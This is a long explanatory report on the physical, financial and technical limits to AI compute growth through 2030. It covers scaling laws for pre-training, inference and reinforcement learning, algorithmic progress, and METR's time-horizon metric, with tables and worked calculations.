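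| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in moving data within and between chips | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that the 10,000-fold increase was probably feasible, and that electricity would become the limit first, followed by chips. It did not examine in detail whether anyone would pay for it. A run of that size would need 400 times the compute of Grok 4. If compute grows 4-fold a year from mid-2025, developers would reach that size in late 2029, and if it grows 3-fold, around the end of 2030. The forecast is therefore still on course, even if growth slows somewhat.

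### Electricity and grid connections

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each needed about 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The training run forecast for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

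American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so 6 gigawatts is a small share of the national supply. Getting that much power to one place is difficult. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had nearly 300 data centres sharing about 5 gigawatts when Epoch AI made its forecast. Spreading a training run over several regions would help if the connections between them were fast enough.

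By late 2026 the largest AI data centres were approaching one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year), and the record computing capacity every seven months (3.3-fold). Computing capacity has grown faster because chips have become more efficient.

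Planned growth in the largest data centres is slower than the recent trend. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site in November 2026, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's data, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, compared with about 5 million if the seven-month trend continued. Another company could still build a larger site by then, but it would probably have to be under construction already, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

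Political opposition is a newer obstacle. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that voters in the November 2026 midterm elections backed limits on data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If yearly additions were doubling every year, a single 30% loss would set them back by about six months. Permanent restrictions would do more damage because they could lower the growth rate.

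### Chip production

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, rather than the processor itself, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI had named the same two bottlenecks in 2024. Manufacturers have since expanded quickly. For example, the total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

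The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter by all manufacturers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading developers have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about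 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

### Construction times

Larger projects also take longer. The table gives the lead times from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
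| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. A company with enough money could in theory order a thousandfold expansion at once, but few investors would risk that before knowing whether revenue from the models will cover the cost. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in smaller steps and check the returns after each one, so the delays add up. At the time of its analysis, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay it to about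 2035.

This slowdown has not yet shown up in OpenAI's spending, which the company expected to roughly triple in 2026, to $50 billion. Developers have found ways to shorten the wait. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Anthropic later rented all of it, which was quick but added no compute to the world's total. Anthropic has also used several construction companies at once, at sites that already had permits and grid connections.

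### Capital

Five large technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has grown by 23%. Epoch AI calculated in June that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life, but they will have to borrow, issue shares or use up savings to keep increasing their spending.

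So far, lenders have been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lend to a separate company that buys the chips, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of this debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which would also be repaid last. Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

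The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. The two views are compatible if they apply to different years. Lenders can finance tens of billions of dollars for one company today but may not be able to finance trillions for the industry by 2030.

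Financial analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending stayed flat, the compute that companies add each year would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Their forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

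### Borrowing and share prices in late 2026

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making it more likely that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread to others. Broadcom's guarantee is a plausible example of circular financing, because Broadcom is insuring lenders against losses on its own customer. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank's estimate that the largest data-centre companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025.

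The Bank is warning about how much damage a shock would do, but it isn't predicting that investment will fall. It expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027. The warning matters for compute mainly because growth now depends more on lenders' confidence than it did when technology companies paid for data centres out of their own earnings.

Share prices had already fallen sharply. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, and an index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2% during the day. Investors worried about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* reported that Nvidia's shares lost another 7% on 4 December amid doubts that AI revenue would cover the cost of infrastructure.

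A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by issuing shares and can make lenders more cautious, but it doesn't reduce the company's cash or cancel its chip orders. Credit markets are therefore a better guide to future compute than share prices. Reuters reported that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, reached a record on 5 November. Such a rise matters more for companies like CoreWeave, which depend on borrowing, than for Microsoft or Alphabet.

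Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that growth would probably continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons why growth might not continue, and both were visible by November 2026. The 2024 study looked mainly at physical limits, and physical supply has so far grown about as fast as the study projected.

### The effect of slower growth in compute

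Whether returns to compute are logarithmic or follow a power law, the pace of progress is proportional to the growth rate g, the natural logarithm of compute's yearly multiple. If growth fell from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the part of progress that comes from compute would therefore slow by a factor of

ln 4.5 / ln 1.5 = 3.7.

The table applies this to the two earlier examples, a test score that rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute and a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The middle column uses the recent growth in AI chip sales.

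| Growth in compute per year | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns: points gained per year | 6.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Power law: time for performance to double | 11 months | 18 months | 3.4 years |
| Slowdown compared with 4.5-fold growth | None | 1.6 times | 3.7 times |

*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar figure, predicting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The same amount of scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

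The slowdown would be gradual if spending merely stopped rising. Suppose the amount of compute added each year had been growing 2.5-fold annually and then grew only 1.5-fold. The total stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, because the additions would remain large compared with the existing stock. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to training.

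Better algorithms would reduce the slowdown. If they kept tripling the value of each unit of compute every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold, and AI progress would slow by a factor of only 1.7. But if compute for experiments sets the pace of algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithms would improve more slowly too, and the factor would be closer to 3.7.

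### Could AI speed up construction?

All these limits depend on people continuing to build data centres, power stations and chip factories at roughly today's speed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could change this in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, giving each of them expert advice in real time and planning whole projects. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots would replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines would build almost anything, and their numbers might double in days or weeks.

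The second stage matters most for the argument because it creates a feedback loop. To estimate its speed, Forethought compared what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. The ratio is about one half, so if factories produced only more factories and machines, they could double in about two years. Forethought thinks expert AI control would shorten this to a year or less. A second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 each, partly by working day and night. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the time and cost of building new factories raise this estimate to about a year.

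Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take three years in total, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematically the number of robots would become infinite after six years. In practice, physical limits such as the supply of materials would stop growth, but Forethought leaves them out of this part of the calculation.

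The argument depends on robots that can do every kind of physical work as well as people, and on people letting them do it. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The tenfold gain in the first stage is also doubtful, because Forethought gets it by multiplying the advantage of the best workers by the advantage of the best companies. The best companies may be more productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two may count some of the same advantage twice.

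A more immediate objection is that faster work would do little to shorten much of the delay in building a data centre, because developers have to wait for permits, grid connections and equipment. The machines for an advanced chip factory alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. If half of the two years needed for a gigawatt site were waiting time that AI could not shorten, even instant construction would only halve the total, as Amdahl's law implies. Epoch AI called the idea that robots and AI could shorten lead times very speculative, and did not expect it to prevent a slowdown in the next few years.

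Even if Forethought is right, the early part of an industrial explosion would not make compute grow faster than it does now. If factories and power stations doubled every year and chips kept improving 1.5-fold, compute would grow about 3-fold a year, roughly as fast as the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025. At first, the robots would mainly let that growth continue beyond what the human economy could support.

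## What more compute buys

The effect of a slowdown in the growth of training compute depends on how much extra compute improves a model. Researchers have measured this most carefully for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means that the correct token typically had a probability of e^(−3), or about 1 in 20, and a loss of 2 means about 1 in 7.

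### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. Amodei, then at OpenAI, advised the project. The loss fell as a power of each of three factors, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting performance. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly affected the loss.

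| What doubles | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% |

The trend for compute held over a 100-million-fold range. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and by early 2022 they had built models with up to 530 billion parameters, most of them trained on about 300 billion tokens.

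A pure power law can't hold forever, because it would take the loss to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off, but two of their formulas contradicted each other beyond 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten. They recommended increasing the amount of data only slowly as compute grew, and past that point one formula predicted a lower loss than the other allowed with so little data. Developers have since trained models with far more than 10²⁴ operations, but they used much more data than Kaplan and colleagues recommended, because that recommendation turned out to be wrong.

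### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split. They trained models of each size for several lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute, varied model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted a formula to all the results. They estimated with all three methods that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

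The two groups disagreed partly because they scheduled training differently. A training run normally begins with large adjustments to the parameters and ends with small ones. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and judged shorter training by the loss partway through, when the adjustments were still large. This made shorter training look less effective than it would have been with a schedule matched to its length. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

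Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Skilled forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run.

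### How much compute halves the loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because writers could always have continued in more than one way. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for having limited training. Together these two make up the reducible loss. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

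Compute is about 6·N·D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade N against D. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, and as the budget C grows the two penalties shrink at the same rate. If N grows as C^a and D as C^(1−a), this requires αa = β(1 − a), which gives a = β/(α + β). The reducible loss then follows

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.154)).

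The fitted constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which biases the data term by about 13%, and a setting had made their fitting program stop too early. Their error ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The new ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods.

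With the corrected exponents, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power 0.18, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

| Increase in compute | Reducible loss left, original fit | Reducible loss left, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 70% | 66% |
| 100-fold | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000-fold | 35% | 29% |
| 10,000-fold | 24% | 19% |

The last row is the increase over GPT-4 that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the reducible loss falls by 24% a year on the corrected fit and halves every 2.6 years. That decline is exponential in the strict sense, but total loss levels off as it approaches E.

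Later research has refined the formula more than it has changed the recommended balance between parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this balance held up well. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a variant that roughly halved the errors within the range of the data on one large collection of training runs (0.41 against 0.77). The variant was barely better than the original when extrapolated far beyond that range (2.32 against 2.46), and developers use scaling laws mainly to extrapolate.

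Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Under the corrected formula, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as much text. That takes only 26% more training compute, and every token the model later produces takes half as much compute. The training penalty grows quickly for smaller models, and a model a quarter of the optimal size would need about 4.5 times the training compute of the optimal one.

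### The scaling paradox

Ord, writing for Forethought, sees a paradox in these results. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each an impressive improvement on the previous model, but each took about 70 times as much compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would normally call a problem intractable if its compute requirements grew this fast. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and that progress has been impressive over time but not per unit of compute.

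The million-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of measure. Loss is a logarithm, so when it fell from 6 to 3, the typical probability of the right token rose from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Accuracy measured by that probability improved 20-fold. The figure of 49 is much lower than a million mainly because it excludes the part of the loss that no model could remove. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that the distance from this floor might be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in loss could bring a large improvement in quality.

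Loss is a poor guide to usefulness. According to the corrected formula, Gopher's loss should have been 2.00 and Chinchilla's 1.97, a difference of just over 1%, but Chinchilla got 7.6 percentage points more of the exam questions right. Despite its lower predicted loss, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

Altman, who puts intelligence at roughly the logarithm of the resources used, draws the opposite conclusion. *Three Observations* adds that developers can apparently spend any amount and still get predictable gains. If the value of those gains rises fast enough, exponential spending makes sense. OpenAI has since published two graphs showing its compute and revenue both tripling every year, as evidence that compute produces better models and better models produce revenue. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett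 and Ord, 2026), Ord doubts that compute is causing the revenue growth. If it were, revenue would have to rise in exact proportion to compute, an exponent of 1, despite changes in training methods, customers and competition. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Two years of matching growth can't show which explanation is right, since any two exponentials will look related.

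The blog post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* points out that logarithmic returns matter less if there are thresholds. If a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem and a $100 query can't, the solution may be worth the thousandfold difference in cost.

Falling costs also make the paradox less severe. If chips keep delivering 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, then in about ten years a training run with 49 times as much compute will cost the same as one does today. If better algorithms also keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the wait falls to 2.6 years. Ord accepts that costs are falling but replies that a lower cost per operation doesn't change how steeply the required compute rises.

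Diminishing returns of this kind also occur outside AI. Under the version of Wright's law for space launches, the cost per kilogram halves when cumulative payload grows about eightfold, and rockets have become much cheaper because companies kept launching more. Pre-training follows a similar law with a smaller exponent, so in this respect a digital system scales somewhat worse than a very physical one, although the two exponents measure different things.

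### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Even if loss falls smoothly, a particular skill can appear abruptly as models grow. Researchers use the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are absent in small models and present in larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to an economy, whose steady overall growth doesn't show which particular inventions are behind it.

Averaging a model's loss over all tokens can hide a sudden improvement in one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing these answers, with a loss of 2 on each, to knowing them all. Its average loss falls by only 0.0002, which would be too small to notice on a chart even though the model has learned arithmetic.

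Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right with probability p earns credit with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
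| Chance of getting the whole answer right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The first row could rise gradually over several generations of models while the second stays near zero and then jumps. The jump would disappear if each correct digit earned partial credit.

This is a good explanation for tests with all-or-nothing scoring, but the jump still matters. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with nine of its ten digits right. The argument matters more for forecasting, because a researcher who measures the smooth quantity may be able to predict a skill while the official score is still zero. The same arithmetic also affects how small gains in accuracy lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

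### Longer answers

Developers can also spend more compute when a model is in use. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Both showed the familiar straight line with compute on a logarithmic axis, as compute increased about 100-fold.

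According to Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%. He finds a similar rate of improvement for an Anthropic model and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test. For other combinations of model and test, accuracy levels off earlier or rises more slowly.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) examines whether o1 did better than brute force. In an earlier experiment, researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Their results also formed straight lines on a logarithmic axis when the share of problems solved was between about 20% and 80%.

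Such a straight line can appear simply because some problems are harder than others. Imagine a test of 100 problems in five groups of 20. The model always solves problems in the first group, and solves those in the other four on average once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. With one attempt per problem it solves about 22 of them, with 10 attempts 35, with 100 attempts 55 and with 1,000 attempts 75. From ten attempts on, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 20 problems, because the model can then solve most of the next group. Repeated guessing can therefore produce the same straight line as careful reasoning, though Forethought suspects that o1 was doing better than guessing.

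OpenAI's test of o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI showed how expensive this kind of progress can be. The most expensive setting scored 88% but cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person could be paid $3 to solve one. It used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. If the cost of a fixed result falls about fourfold a year, a 1,000-fold reduction takes five years. At that rate, the performance OpenAI demonstrated three months after o1 would not become affordable until around 2030.

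In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains due to longer answers from those due to better training. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model that Anthropic probably developed it from. On three tests, he estimated how well the reasoning model would do if its answers were only as long as the earlier model's.

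| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers were up to 30 times as long as the earlier model's. Researchers at Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to training, but the newer model's short answers in their comparison were still twice as long as the earlier model's. Ord corrects for this, so his split is probably more accurate for these two models. But the earlier model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Training made longer answers worthwhile, so part of the gain in the last column is also due to training. The split is most useful for working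 out costs, because longer answers make every use of the model more expensive.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. In the o1 charts, 100 times as much of this training raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. When returns are logarithmic, halving the gain from each tenfold increase doubles the number of tenfold increases needed, which squares the total factor. Ord therefore estimates that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in this training, which fits his estimate.

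Reinforcement learning was still cheap to scale up at first, because developers had used so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly 10. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimates that matching the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, which is infeasible. This figure is rough, because it combines two uncertain conversion rates, one between pre-training and inference and one between inference and reinforcement learning.

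In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord doesn't expect developers to abandon pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference. If each has logarithmic returns, the best plan is to divide compute in proportion to the gain from doubling each one, perhaps 3 parts pre-training to 1 part reinforcement learning and 2 parts inference. In February 2026 he expected only a little slowing that year and a noticeable slowdown from 2027, so the main part of his forecast can't be tested yet. He also allows that new methods may take over as old ones run out, so that a series of S-curves forms one long upward trend, as happened with computer chips.

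The straight lines in the o1 charts are probably the middle sections of S-curves, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such a curve in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one AI chip). Their formula for the share of problems solved, R, is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

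Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first of these tenfold increases adds 41% of the total gain and the third adds 8%, so extrapolating from the first would greatly overestimate the third.

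Khatri and colleagues used the formula to forecast their largest run. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters, and the curve closely predicted the score up to 100,000 GPU-hours. That is a good result for planning, but the forecast covers only one doubling of compute. The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

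Their more important finding is that the ceiling can be raised. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and the choice of training objective also moved it. Many other popular changes only got the model to the same ceiling sooner. Larger models had higher ceilings, and according to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, one matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Each S-curve therefore describes one model, one set of problems and one method, and developers can move to a higher curve by changing any of them.

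For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two open models, with 14 and 12 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. After training, the models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. This suggests that training had made them favour certain approaches and neglect others that occasionally worked. On 240 questions, the average number of different approaches in the same number of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

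Although the training narrowed the range, it also raised the larger model's success rate on a planning task it had rarely solved, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. About 13% of the trained model's answers to the 240 questions used an approach missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question, though a larger sample might have included some of these. Cheng and colleagues also derived both the S-curve and the straight line as approximations of the same process. The fitted curves predicted later training better for some training problems and test subjects than for others. These models are small by the standards of 2026, but the results support Ord's concern that reinforcement learning improves skills mainly where answers are easy to check, so benchmarks of those skills may overstate progress elsewhere.

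### Algorithmic progress

Better methods let developers reach a given result with less compute, and researchers measure algorithmic progress by the size of that reduction. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁵ operations would take 3.3×10²⁴ a year later and 4×10²² after five years. If the compute used grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for somewhat over 40% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale.

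The estimate is uncertain and comes mainly from pre-training. Prices have sometimes fallen much faster. *Three Observations* reports that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But prices also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and companies' profit margins, so they don't measure algorithms alone. For reasoning models, Ord found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. Part of that saving came from extra reinforcement learning, which uses more compute rather than a better algorithm.

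Nobody knows how long the savings can continue. Forethought guesses that more than a thousandfold improvement is still possible. At a factor of three a year, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years.

Ord treats algorithmic progress as a constant factor. If a gain in quality needs 49 times the compute, it still does after a year of better algorithms, but the starting point and the target each need only a third as much compute as before. This is a fair description of many improvements, but some save proportionally more compute as models get larger, such as the change from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues'. Using the corrected exponents, the table shows how many times more compute the older advice needs for the same loss, as compute grows from a small scale at which both recommend the same model.

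| Growth in compute under the older advice | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed, compared with the newer advice | 1.4 times | 3.8 times | 16 times |

The two methods perform almost the same at small scale, but at the largest scale the newer one is worth as much as two and a half years of average algorithmic progress. In reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues found that some methods did better with little compute but fell behind with more. A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress can therefore understate progress at the frontier and overstate it for small models. Researchers also can't always replace large experiments with many small ones, which could limit how far AI can speed up its own development.

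## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures how much work a model can do on its own, in hours of human work, which loss and exam scores don't show. It has become the best-known evidence that AI capability grows exponentially. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI 2027 forecast team called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

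### Measuring a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The table gives some examples.

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
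| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. Each AI model, working as an agent with tools, tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts.

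Models succeed less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline for each model with a logistic curve,

p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, σ is the S-shaped function that keeps p between 0 and 1, and h and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success declines, because the formula makes the odds of success equal to (h/t)^β. For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, the odds on a one-hour task are 2^0.86, or 1.8 to 1, which is a 64% chance. The chance is 50% at two hours and 36% at four. METR also reports the length at which the curve passes 80%, which for this model is 24 minutes.

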